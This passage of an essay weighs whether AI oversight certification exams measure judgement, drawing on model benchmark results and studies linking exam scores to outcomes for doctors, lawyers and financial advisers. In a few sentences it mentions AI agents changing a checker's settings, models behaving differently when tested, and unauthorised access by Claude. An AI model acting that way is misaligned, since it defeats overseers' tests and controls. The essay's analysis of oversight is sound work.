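A panel can do better. If three such researchers voted on each answer, the majority would be wrong only about 5% of the time, and with five researchers, about 2%. Certification bodies already use panels to review their questions, so this is a fair defence of their answer keys. That defence depends on the experts making independent mistakes and on each question having a right answer.

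The researchers' discussions suggest that voting would solve only part of the problem. Baig and colleagues attribute 37% of the disagreements to misreading, confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question, or ignorance of earlier work. Clearer writing and more time might remove many of these, since the researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. But in 23% of cases they had different expectations about how AI systems or research techniques would behave, and in another 21% they disagreed about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. A vote on such matters shows which view is more popular on the panel.

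Exam writers can avoid the difficulty by dropping any question on which experts disagree. The remaining questions will be fair to candidates, but they will cover the easier part of the work. In the TASTE study, the filters that raised agreement also removed most of the judgements. An exam in AI oversight could ask whether a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, since specialists accept that it may. It could hardly ask whether Anthropic or the AI Security Institute is right about why newer models behave better, although an overseer may have to form a view on such disputes.

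TASTE may overstate the difficulty for oversight, because the researchers were predicting the value of work that nobody had done. Many oversight questions are about past events, such as whether an agent changed the checker's settings, and an investigator can eventually establish the answer. An exam body could therefore build questions from past incidents whose cause is now known, and base the answer key on the facts instead of a vote.

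When the facts are uncertain, exam writers can still ask what to do next. Experts who disagree about why a model behaves well may agree on which further test would help to settle it. Medical educators have also developed script concordance tests, which give partial credit for answers chosen by a minority of an expert panel. If six of ten panel members choose one answer, three choose another and one chooses a third, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 of a mark. This reflects disagreement better than accepting only one answer, but it still penalises a candidate who has seen something that most of the panel missed.

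### Language models as a test case

Language models offer an unusual check on what professional exams measure, because researchers can give the same model an exam and a very different task. Witherspoon and colleagues (2025) found that models do very well on the AIGP practice exam. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on mock exams for Chartered Financial Analysts, a qualification for investment professionals. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first of the three levels, which is all multiple choice, and 92.0% on the written answers at the third level, so its success did not depend on having options to choose from.

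On TASTE, which tests how well a model predicts which of two proposals experienced researchers will prefer, the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between about 41% and 60%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points, and almost all were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Baig and colleagues place Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE.

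TASTE is itself a multiple-choice test, with two options per question. It supports the case for the format by showing that choosing between fixed answers can be hard even for models that do well on professional exams. TASTE differs from those exams in the content of its questions and the source of its answer key.

One of the models' weaknesses looks like a habit from exams, favoring the most direct answer to the question. This usually helps on an exam, but an overseer sometimes has to see that the question is the wrong one. The models and the researchers had both been instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its research question. When both proposals came from the same question, the models' explanations suggest that they relied on this anyway in 42% of cases. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 did better, at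 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions.

Models might also have scored low on TASTE because they were right where the researchers were wrong. Errors in the key probably don't fully explain the low scores, because under the simplified assumptions above, a perfect judge would agree with the key 87% of the time, much more often than any model did. But those assumptions may fail if the researchers share mistaken beliefs, as ten people from two research programmes may well do.

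Models do much better on questions that can be settled by measurement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did the coding. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experimental computing as the best expert attempts to reach the same result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) likewise found that AI agents developed better methods than 28 experienced researchers for reducing faults such as deception in other models. The study used benchmarks to determine which methods worked.

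The models have more trouble deciding what is worth doing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work on political economy, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. These results make it less likely that TASTE's low scores are due only to its ten researchers, although what researchers choose to publish is also an imperfect measure of good judgement.

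A similar gap can appear between performance on tests and performance in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These results rule out one argument for the certification exams, that nobody could answer the questions without the judgement oversight requires. A model can answer such questions and still do poorly when it has to judge a proposal or complete a piece of work. An association that claims its exam measures judgement needs to support that claim with evidence from the people who take the exam, not only with the content of the questions.

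The association can still reply that abilities found separately in machines may go together in people. Someone who knows how evaluations go wrong may have learned this by running evaluations that went wrong. A correct answer about the coding agent could then be a good sign of that person's practical judgement, even though the same answer from a model is not a good sign of the model's.

How true this is probably depends on how people prepare. A candidate who has learned the syllabus from a 30-hour course is in some ways closer to the model than to the experienced reviewer, and a popular certification attracts more such candidates. An exam body could investigate this cheaply by asking candidates about their experience and comparing their scores. If newcomers who had just finished a course scored as well as people who had spent five years examining AI systems, the exam would not be measuring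 what those people had learned in that time. A large gap would be more encouraging, though it would not prove that the experienced candidates were good at their jobs.

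## Exam scores and patient outcomes in medicine

The best evidence that written exam scores can be related to later job performance comes from medicine. American doctors take multiple-choice exams, hospitals and insurers record who treated each patient, and deaths can be counted without subjective judgment. Researchers who linked these records for hundreds of thousands of hospital stays have repeatedly found that doctors with higher scores have slightly lower patient death rates. Many of these researchers work for the organizations that run the exams.

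### Licensing exams in Pennsylvania

Most US doctors must pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to get a licence. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) compared doctors' scores on the written part of the second step with their patients' mortality. The study covered 2,525 doctors, all trained abroad, and 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania from 2003 to 2009 for heart attacks or congestive heart failure. After adjusting for the severity of the illness and for characteristics of the doctors and hospitals, it found that each extra point on the exam was associated with 0.2% lower mortality. A difference of one standard deviation, roughly 20 points, therefore corresponds to about 4% lower mortality. At the time, Norcini and Boulet worked for a research foundation set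 up by the commission that certifies foreign-trained doctors and requires this exam.

Norcini's second study, published in 2024 with staff of the National Board of Medical Examiners, was funded by candidates' exam fees. It covered 196,881 hospital stays from 2017 to 2019 for five conditions, including pneumonia and stroke. It included more than 1,750 family doctors and general internists, according to the exam programme's own announcement, USMLE's *New Study* (2023). Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's average score across the three steps of the exam was associated with 5.5% lower odds of the patient dying in hospital.

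Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data with a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. They kept one stay per patient, which left 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. They estimated that the odds of death were 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in exam score (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). This study also came from within the National Board.

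### Board exams and hospital doctors

After residency, the supervised training that follows medical school, US internists can seek certification from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). The law doesn't require it, but many hospitals and insurers expect it. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) follows 6,898 new hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating inpatients, and examines outcomes from 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans.

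Patients of doctors in the top quarter on ABIM's exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days. High scorers consulted specialists 2.4% more often, perhaps because they recognised more readily when they needed help. Scores were not associated with length of stay or 30-day readmissions. Gray is a researcher at ABIM.

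ABIM also runs a continuous knowledge assessment, in which certified doctors answer up to 30 questions a quarter and may look things up. According to ABIM's announcement (2025), a later study by Gray and others covered more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays. Seven-day mortality was again 8% lower for patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter than for those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. The patients had been treated in the two years before their doctors began the assessment, so the study links scores to recent performance but does not show that they predict later performance.

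ABIM said in its press release about the first study, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), that readers could "draw a straight line" from good exam performance to good outcomes. The later study's results don't look like a straight line. *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, a hostile commentary in Sensible Medicine, reports that doctors in the top quarter of exam scores had 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays than those in the bottom quarter, while the two middle quarters had 3.8 and 3.9 fewer. Almost the whole difference was between the bottom quarter and everyone else. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a gradual improvement, but on these figures an exam would be more useful for screening out people who know too little than for choosing between people who know enough.

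### How large the differences are

An 8% difference in mortality sounds bigger than it is, because few patients die. The absolute differences are as follows.

| Study | Doctors compared | Relative difference | Deaths per 1,000 | Fewer deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norcini and colleagues, 2014 | One standard deviation apart | 4% | About 27, taken from the later Pennsylvania data | About 1.1 |
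| Abulela and colleagues, 2025 | One standard deviation apart | 6% | 27 | About 1.6 |
| Gray and colleagues, 2024 | Top and bottom quarters | 8% | 35 | 2.8 |
| Continuous assessment, 2025 | Top and bottom quarters | 8% | About 53 in the bottom quarter, implied by the other figures | 4.1 |

Even if doctors caused the whole difference in death rates in the 2024 ABIM study, a hospital would need to move about 360 patients from doctors with bottom-quarter scores to doctors with top-quarter scores to prevent one death within a week. Across millions of hospital stays, that would still save many lives. The relative difference shrank to 3.5% at 30 days, but 88 in 1,000 patients had died by then, so the absolute difference was about 3.1 deaths per 1,000, much the same as at seven days. This suggests that high scorers' patients were not just dying a few weeks later, though the 30-day estimate is very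 uncertain.

The difference is nearly useless for judging one doctor. Doctors in that study averaged 66 patient stays each. At the average death rate, 2.3 of those patients would die in the first week, and the gap between the top and bottom quarters is about 0.2 deaths.

Abulela and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of the correlation between doctors' exam scores and their effects on patient survival. In their model, doctors' effects on the log odds of death have a standard deviation of about 0.45. A difference of one standard deviation in exam score shifts the log odds by about 0.06. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a correlation of about 0.14. By the earlier formula for a correlation between score and skill, a doctor in the top half on the exam would have about a 54% chance of being in the top half for effect on survival.

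The 0.45 covers only survival in hospital, which is one part of a doctor's work, so it isn't a correlation with medical skill in general. It may also include differences between patients that the researchers couldn't measure. Goodwin, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients*, studied 1,099 hospitalists in Texas and found that their patients' 30-day mortality varied very little from doctor to doctor. If doctors differ that little, exam scores may account for a larger share of a smaller difference. Either way, one doctor's score is a weak predictor of how that doctor's patients will fare.

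### Supervisors' ratings

At the end of residency, US training programmes rate each doctor on a set of competencies called milestones. Gray and colleagues compared doctors rated high with doctors rated low and found no association with any of the outcomes they measured, even though the raters had watched the doctors work for years and might be expected to know more than an exam can reveal. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

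The confidence interval ran from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more, so high ratings could still be linked to a small reduction in deaths. But exam scores predicted deaths better for the same doctors and patients. Ratings may be less predictive because programmes define "high" differently and supervisors are reluctant to mark down doctors they have trained. Bruce Landon, the study's senior author, still sees a use for different kinds of assessment. Harvard's account of the research, republished by Medical Xpress as *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024), suggests that ratings can help the people who run training programmes.

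Supervisors' ratings also seem to reflect aspects of care that mortality rates don't measure. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* followed doctors from adult primary care specialties into their first year of independent work. Patients gave better marks for behaviour and communication to the doctors whom supervisors had rated higher for professionalism and communication.

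Supervisors' opinions are by far the easiest measure to collect for checking an AI oversight exam, but they could mislead in either direction. One of the family medicine studies reviewed in *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found no correlation between licensing scores and milestone ratings. Someone who looked only at those ratings could have concluded that the exam was worthless, even though higher scores on it are associated with fewer patient deaths. A poor exam could also look valid if supervisors and examiners both reward people who talk well about the work.

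### Complaints and discipline

Canadian researchers have linked exam scores to a wider range of outcomes. *Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice* (Wenghofer and Boulet, 2022) reviewed this work for a task force of the council that runs the exams. Boulet had been the council's interim director of assessment. Most of the evidence came from Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues, who followed doctors in Quebec and Ontario, in some cases for seven to ten years after the exam. Doctors with higher scores referred more women for mammograms, prescribed more appropriately and received fewer complaints. The association did not weaken as the doctors gained experience.

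The details of Tamblyn's results are more persuasive than their general direction. Until 2021 the council had two exams, a written one and a practical one in which examiners watched candidates deal with patients at a series of stations. Communication scores in the practical exam had the strongest association with later complaints about communication, while scores for gathering information and solving problems had none. This match would be harder to explain if the exams only identified people who are good at everything or who got the best jobs. However, researchers who compare many scores with many outcomes will find some plausible matches by chance, and neither exam predicted complaints about professionalism.

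*Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians' Future Performance* (2024) is a newer and much smaller study, of 539 family doctors in Alberta. The medical council analysed the data with the provincial regulator. Thirty-eight of the doctors had at least one complaint that the regulator had not dismissed. Each point lost on the written exam was associated with 0.6% higher odds of such a complaint. The paper reports this as 60% higher odds per standard deviation, multiplying 0.6% by 100 points, but odds compound, so the figure is closer to 80%. For a doctor with an average risk of 7%, scoring a standard deviation lower would mean a risk of about 12%.

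That would be a much larger effect than those on mortality, but the evidence for it is weak. The model has eight predictors and only 38 doctors with complaints, which is fewer than five per predictor, whereas statisticians usually want at least ten. The researchers also used a significance threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The practical exam predicted nothing, although everyone in the sample had passed it.

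Studies in other countries have found similar results. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in two postgraduate exams to later sanctions by the regulator. In Ethiopia, Asemu, Yigzaw and colleagues (2024), in *Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality*, studied 56 anaesthetists who had taken a multiple-choice licensing exam. Each additional percentage point was associated with 18% lower odds that a patient had a critical incident, such as a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Scores had no significant association with following safety standards or with patients' satisfaction. The 18% figure is hard to believe because it implies that scoring one standard deviation (8.5 points) higher goes with about 80% lower odds, many times the effect in the large American studies. Small samples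 often produce exaggerated estimates.

### The missing failures

The licensing studies don't include people who never passed, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Abulela and colleagues think it makes their estimate too low, and defenders of exams often say the same.

Studying only doctors who passed understates the difference by an amount that depends on how many candidates never pass. If one in ten never passes and scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among those who pass is about 84% of the standard deviation among all candidates. A 6% difference per standard deviation among the doctors studied would then be about 7% among all candidates. If half never passed, it would be about 10%. This calculation holds only if each point makes as much difference below the pass mark as above it. If the pattern in the continuous assessment, where the lowest scorers did distinctly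 worse than everyone else, continues further down, the people who failed might have been far more dangerous than these estimates imply. Nobody can check this, because people who never pass are not licensed to treat patients.

Wenghofer and Boulet found some evidence that doctors who needed several attempts to pass did worse in practice than those who passed first time. An earlier study in Alberta, from 2020, found more complaints against doctors who had failed the written exam at their first attempt and passed later. These findings support the suggestion that an employer should ask how many attempts somebody needed.

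Most of the research compares doctors with high scores to doctors with low ones, but an employer looking at a certification sees only a pass. Some doctors practise without board certification, so researchers can make a closer comparison, between certified and uncertified doctors. The results there are weaker. Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, concluded that the literature did not strongly support the assumption that certified internists have better patient outcomes. In Abulela and colleagues' data, certified doctors' patients had about 13% lower odds of death after adjusting for licensing scores and other characteristics, but the estimate was so uncertain that the researchers dropped certification from their final model.

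### Hospitals, teams and the critics

Good hospitals may attract doctors with high scores, and those doctors' patients may survive because of the hospitals' nurses and equipment. Abulela and colleagues attribute about 12% of the variation in mortality to hospitals and only 5% to doctors. They allow for differences in mortality between hospitals, but they assume that a hospital's quality is unrelated to its doctors' scores, which may be false.

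Gray and colleagues dealt with this better by comparing doctors within the same hospital. They found an 8% difference between the top and bottom quarters of scorers. On a bell curve, the averages of those quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so the difference is roughly 3% per standard deviation, about half the Pennsylvania estimate. The exams, doctors and patients also differed, so differences between hospitals may not explain the whole gap between the two estimates. But we would expect a smaller effect within hospitals if part of the Pennsylvania result came from good hospitals hiring high scorers.

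Bryan Carmody, a paediatrician who writes about medical exams, made nine criticisms of the 2024 Pennsylvania study in The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*. Some concern the exam's own staff, who chose how to model the data, did not explain their choice of variables, and used scores that no outsider can obtain. Carmody mentions an experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same football data and got 29 different results. Abulela and colleagues got a similar estimate to the Pennsylvania study's with a different model, which is some reassurance, but their work came from the same organisation and outsiders still cannot obtain the data.

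Carmody also objects that the study left out patients who were transferred between hospitals, and that it left out doctors who described themselves as hospitalists even though it was about hospital care. The ABIM research covers only hospitalists, so it fills the second gap.

Carmody's fundamental objection is that teams treat patients, so a death cannot be attributed to a single attending doctor. He goes too far in arguing that nothing else in the study matters if this attribution is unreliable. If researchers credit patients to the wrong doctors more or less at random, a real effect will look smaller, and a false one is unlikely to appear. The objection is stronger if high scorers tend to work with other high scorers, because each of them then gets credit for the whole team's results.

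Another of his explanations is that the association is real but arises from how the scores are used. Residency programmes use licensing scores to choose trainees, so a slightly higher score can lead to better training and then a better job. Comparing doctors within a hospital removes some of the effect of the better job but not the effect of the training. This may not matter to an employer who only wants to know which doctor to hire, since the score would still be informative. But it would be informative because programmes had used it to select trainees, and a new exam not yet used for selection would lack that advantage.

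The commentary in Sensible Medicine makes similar complaints about the continuous assessment study. It adds that the doctors had chosen to enrol and that three of the study's authors were ABIM employees, and it calls a difference of 0.4 percentage points "pure noise". Chance alone is a poor explanation, since the larger 2024 study found nearly the same relative difference, but bias is harder to dismiss. In December 2024, JAMA printed letters from Brateanu, Auron and colleagues responding to the larger study, with a reply from Gray and Landon.

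None of these studies can show that having an exam makes patients safer. Britain's medical regulator commissioned a review of that question when it was planning a national exam. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) found that exam performance correlated with some patient outcomes and complaints, but found no causal evidence, and called the debate "strong on opinion but weak on validity evidence". The large ABIM studies came later and strengthen the case that scores carry information, but they do not answer the causal question. Wenghofer and Boulet, who favour exams, acknowledge that comparisons of countries with and without them have found few differences in patient outcomes.

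### What would have to hold for AI oversight

The medical results suggest that multiple-choice exams can measure more than test-taking skill. Whether this also holds for exams in AI oversight depends on how similar the two fields are.

Medical exams draw on a fairly settled body of knowledge. Trials have shown which treatments work after a heart attack, so a doctor who knows the right answer knows something that keeps patients alive. Some of the knowledge used in AI oversight is also settled, such as the statistics of rare conditions and the text of a law already in force. How to catch misaligned behaviour is not yet settled, and researchers still disagree about what an AI audit is. Wenghofer and Boulet warn that even in medicine, a proven link between exam scores and patient outcomes may stop holding as practice changes. AI systems change much faster than the treatment of heart failure.

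The doctors in these studies also had long supervised training. The new hospitalists had all finished residency, so their scores reflected differences among people who had already learned to examine patients and recognise an emergency. No study followed people who had read the textbooks but never worked on a ward. AI certifications today mostly do not require comparable training. The AIGP admits candidates who have studied the material but have no practical experience. ISACA comes closer by requiring an audit or accounting credential, but the experience behind that credential need not involve AI.

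However, an AI exam could be more informative than a medical one because its candidates are more varied. Medical exams compare people with much the same training. If experienced overseers score well on an AI exam and complete beginners score badly, the exam will separate two groups whose work differs greatly. That advantage disappears if a short course can bring beginners up to the same score.

Doctors also see many similar cases. A hospitalist treats pneumonia again and again and often learns within days whether the treatment worked, so knowledge has many chances to affect the outcome. Someone who monitors a hospital's scan-reading tool is in a similar position, but someone who investigates AI agents sees few serious incidents, and each differs from the last.

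Finally, researchers have to be able to count the outcomes. Detecting the difference that Gray and colleagues found would take about 68,000 hospital stays in each of the two groups, and more because patients of the same doctor are not independent. Judging each overseer's work directly would take far fewer people, but only if researchers had a trustworthy way to judge it. A group of hospitals could count the bleeds that both a scan-reading tool and its overseers missed, if someone rechecked the scans. For misaligned behaviour, even the total number of cases is uncertain. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access by Claude missed one of the four cases the company now knows of.

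## Exam scores and conduct in law, finance and auditing

Lawyers, investment advisers and auditors apply rules, weigh evidence and check other people's work, so their jobs are closer to AI oversight than a hospital doctor's is. Because their work has no outcome as clear as a patient's death, researchers have had to use substitutes, such as colleagues' ratings or public discipline, and the results depend a good deal on the choice of substitute.

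### Ratings of new lawyers in Nevada

Scott, Goggin and colleagues describe their study, *Putting the Bar to the Test*, as the first to compare bar exam scores with new lawyers' effectiveness. They obtained first-attempt scores for 1,414 lawyers who sat Nevada's exam between 2014 and early 2020 and later joined the state's bar. Of these lawyers, 524 (37%) agreed to take part. The participants rated themselves on five skills, and each named two supervisors, two peers and a judge, who rated them on 26 skills, such as identifying the relevant facts in a case and writing persuasively. The scale ran from 1 to 5, with examples of behaviour at each level.

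The table shows how many points higher lawyers were rated if they had scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and time since the exam. The last column gives the highest correlation each score could have had with any one group's ratings, based on the share of variation in the ratings that the score explained before those adjustments.

| Part of the exam | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges | Correlation, at most |
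|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Multiple choice | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Practical written tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Essays on legal subjects | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Ethics essay alone | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Scott and colleagues conclude that these differences are too small to matter in practice. Two of them, in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), call the link between multiple-choice scores and ratings "negligible, although positive". That slightly understates the link, because the article divides each difference by five, so that a tenth of a point becomes 2%, even though hardly anyone used the bottom of the scale. Self-ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.44, so a tenth of a point is nearly a quarter of a standard deviation.

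A correlation of 0.35 would also be much higher than the rough figure of 0.14 for doctors' scores and patient survival. By the earlier formula, a lawyer in the top half on the exam would have about a 61% chance of being in the top half on ratings. This would be somewhat useful to an employer who knew nothing else about the candidates, but it is a weak reason to keep someone out of a profession. The figure of 0.35 is also the highest consistent with the data for any group of raters, and peers' ratings had almost no relationship with exam scores.

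The same two authors report a modest correlation between the written parts of the exam and judges' ratings, but their detailed results give little support to the idea that written answers are a better test. Higher scores on the multiple-choice questions, the practical tasks and the essays were each associated with the same 0.15-point rise in judges' ratings. Only the result for the essays was statistically significant, and the estimates are too uncertain to show that one format predicted the ratings better than another.

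The ratings also have weaknesses. Lawyers chose their own raters, and a poor lawyer would presumably choose friendly ones. Raters who gave a lawyer a high mark for one of the 26 skills tended to give high marks for the rest, so the skills behaved statistically like one. Scott and colleagues interpret that one skill as effectiveness as a lawyer, but it could partly be how much the rater liked the person. The groups of raters also agreed only modestly with each other. If, for example, reliability were 0.5 for the ratings and 0.9 for the exam, the two would correlate at only about 0.67, even if the exam measured exactly what the raters had in mind.

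As in medicine, the data exclude people who never passed. The study partly makes up for this by using results from first attempts, which 84 of the 524 participants had failed. About half of those 84 earned ratings at or above the average, which Scott and colleagues treat as evidence that little can be inferred about a lawyer from a failed attempt. But supervisors rated participants who had passed the first time about a quarter of a point higher than those who had not, a statistically significant difference.

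The research team included people from both sides of the debate. Rick Trachok, who chaired Nevada's board of bar examiners, and David Faigman, a law school dean who had criticised California's exam in the press, turned their disagreement into a joint study (UC Law SF, 2025). UC Law SF also says that AccessLex, a non-profit that supports research on legal education, gave them a grant, although the journal article declares no funding. Weatherford (2025) reports in *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* that Nevada's supreme court has since approved a different licensing exam.

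In an experiment by Foster, which Scott and colleagues cite, sixteen practising lawyers with a reputation for excellence sat a simulated version of the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest questions right. The group was small, and its members had no reason to try hard. Still, the result weakens one possible defence of the exam, that it tests knowledge lawyers need and was never meant to rank them. If good lawyers can forget much of what the exam covers, not all of it can be necessary for the work each of them does.

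### Discipline over a lawyer's career

Research on lawyer discipline offers more support for the bar exam. For *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (2019), Anderson and Muller collected public records on about 240,000 California lawyers. They had no individual exam scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admission test results at the lawyer's law school. In their model, someone who scored 1440, then the pass mark, had an 8.8% chance of public discipline over 35 years, compared with 3.7% for a typical first-time passer and 19% for someone who scored 1330, the lowest pass mark then under discussion.

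This method gives every graduate of a law school the same score, so it can't separate exam scores from other differences between schools. For example, graduates of less prestigious schools may more often work alone for individual clients, and Scott and colleagues point out that most discipline falls on lawyers in solo or small practices.

Anderson and Muller's second comparison uses the month in which lawyers joined the California bar instead of estimated scores. Those who join in December have mostly passed the exam at the first attempt, while more than half of those who join in June have failed before. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group had been disciplined, compared with 9.1% of the June group. Since each group includes both first-time passers and people who had failed before, Anderson and Muller also estimate separate rates of about 3.8% for the former and over 12% for the latter.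 The difference is large, but nearly nine in ten of those who had failed before had no public record of discipline.

Jeffrey Kinsler found a similar pattern among 7,256 lawyers in Tennessee. Those who passed the bar exam on the second attempt were twice as likely to be disciplined as those who passed on the first. The legal blog Excess of Democracy quotes his conclusion that the link was strongest early in lawyers' careers and also held for discipline over incompetence or lack of diligence. But the number of attempts may add little to what an employer could learn elsewhere. In a Connecticut study that Anderson and Muller cite, failing the exam no longer significantly predicted discipline once the researchers allowed for law school rank and grades.

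None of these studies shows that requiring the exam protects clients. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) comes closer because it studies a change in the rules. Until the 1980s, four US states each let graduates of one local law school practise without taking the exam, which is known as diploma privilege. Rozema compared how sanctions against those schools' graduates changed after the states abolished the privilege with how sanctions changed among lawyers in nearby states whose rules stayed the same.

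In their first ten years, 1.7% of lawyers who had not taken the bar exam received a public sanction, compared with 0.8% to 2.0% of those who had passed it. Over 25 years, requiring the exam reduced the share from 5.1% to 3.9%, or 12 fewer sanctioned lawyers per 1,000, according to the article's conclusion, which TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021) reprints. The states also changed other rules at about the same time, including adding a separate ethics exam, so the bar exam may not account for the whole reduction.

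The benefit took surprisingly long to appear. If the exam worked by excluding people who knew too little law, we might expect the difference to be greatest in the early years, before experience made up for what they didn't know. Anderson and Muller found almost no discipline in the first ten years, which may be too little to reveal a difference. Or the exam may screen for something more lasting than legal knowledge, such as diligence.

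Two other studies found no benefit. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020), a study of up to 48 jurisdictions, found no relationship between the pass mark and rates of complaints, charges or discipline. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* found that lawyers in Wisconsin, which still has diploma privilege, receive about as many complaints as lawyers elsewhere. But comparisons between states are a weak test, because some states discipline lawyers far more readily than others. In 2019 the rate of public discipline in Alabama and Iowa was ten times that in Alaska and Rhode Island. A gap that size could easily hide an effect as small as the one Rozema found. Within Wisconsin, lawyers who used the privilege were disciplined at the same rate as other lawyers. This is better evidence, though the two groups may differ in where they trained and what work they do.

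Discipline is also an incomplete measure of competence. Only about one US lawyer in 400 was disciplined in 2019, and most cases begin with a complaint, so misconduct that clients don't notice rarely leads to discipline. Some misconduct, such as failing to return clients' calls, has little to do with what the exam tests.

### Investment advisers and the ethics questions

In finance, a change to an exam's content made it possible to test whether the content affects how people behave. Financial representatives in the United States must pass certain exams before they can sell investment advice. One of these is the Series 66, a multiple-choice exam with a part on rules and ethics, including an adviser's duty to put the client's interests first, and a technical part on investments and markets.

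On 1 January 2010, the share of Series 66 exam questions on rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%. The outline of the new version, NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011), allots 15% of the exam to the characteristics of investments and 5% to economics and business, including three questions on types of risk.

The change created a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides people into groups that researchers can compare. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. The data covered nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017 (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*). Advisers who had passed the older version, which covered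 more ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year.

People who passed the older version had also qualified earlier. The researchers controlled for experience and for the firm's reputation, but other things may have changed along with the questions. Pass the Test (2009), an exam preparation company, warned its customers that the pass mark would rise from 71% to 75% on the same day. The higher pass mark is a poor explanation for the result, because it should, if anything, have kept out more weak candidates and made the later group better. A more worrying possibility is that candidates who knew about the change chose which version to take, with conscientious people hurrying to sit the one they had studied for. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that such selection doesn't account for the whole difference.

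Some of the effect could come from knowing the rules, since an adviser who has learned what to disclose is less likely to forget it. But Walsh, in *Can ethics be taught?*, MIT's summary of the research, reports that the two groups also differed in cases such as fraud and theft. Advisers don't need an exam to know that theft is wrong, so this difference suggests that the exam affected what they considered acceptable. In MIT Sloan's press release, *Can ethics be taught?*, Sutherland suggests that ethics training makes people value their reputation more and makes misconduct more psychologically distressing.

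The effect was strongest among the least experienced advisers. It was small or absent among advisers who already had misconduct on their records, and often among those at firms where misconduct was common. Advisers who had passed the older version were also more likely to leave firms before a scandal. At Wells Fargo, which had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, they were the most likely to leave after the scandal became public.

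### Measuring and teaching

The adviser study compares people who passed one version of the exam with people who passed another. It doesn't compare high scorers with low scorers, so it doesn't show whether people with higher scores behave better. The older version seems to have improved conduct through what candidates had to study for it.

Studying for an exam can improve people's work even if their scores don't show who will do it well. Suppose that every version of an AI oversight exam had several questions on missing and faked records, and that every candidate therefore learned to check for them and answered correctly. The questions would be worth keeping if the candidates went on to check records at work, even though a statistician might recommend dropping them because they wouldn't separate good overseers from poor ones. Conversely, a test of general reasoning might pick out people who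 will do well without making them any better prepared.

The two functions need different evidence. Researchers can find out what an exam measures by comparing high and low scorers on the same exam, as the Nevada study did. Finding out what it teaches requires comparing people who prepared for different exams, or for none. The Nevada study therefore doesn't show that studying for the bar exam is a waste of time. Rozema's results could reflect both functions, since the new requirement kept some graduates out of the profession and made the rest study.

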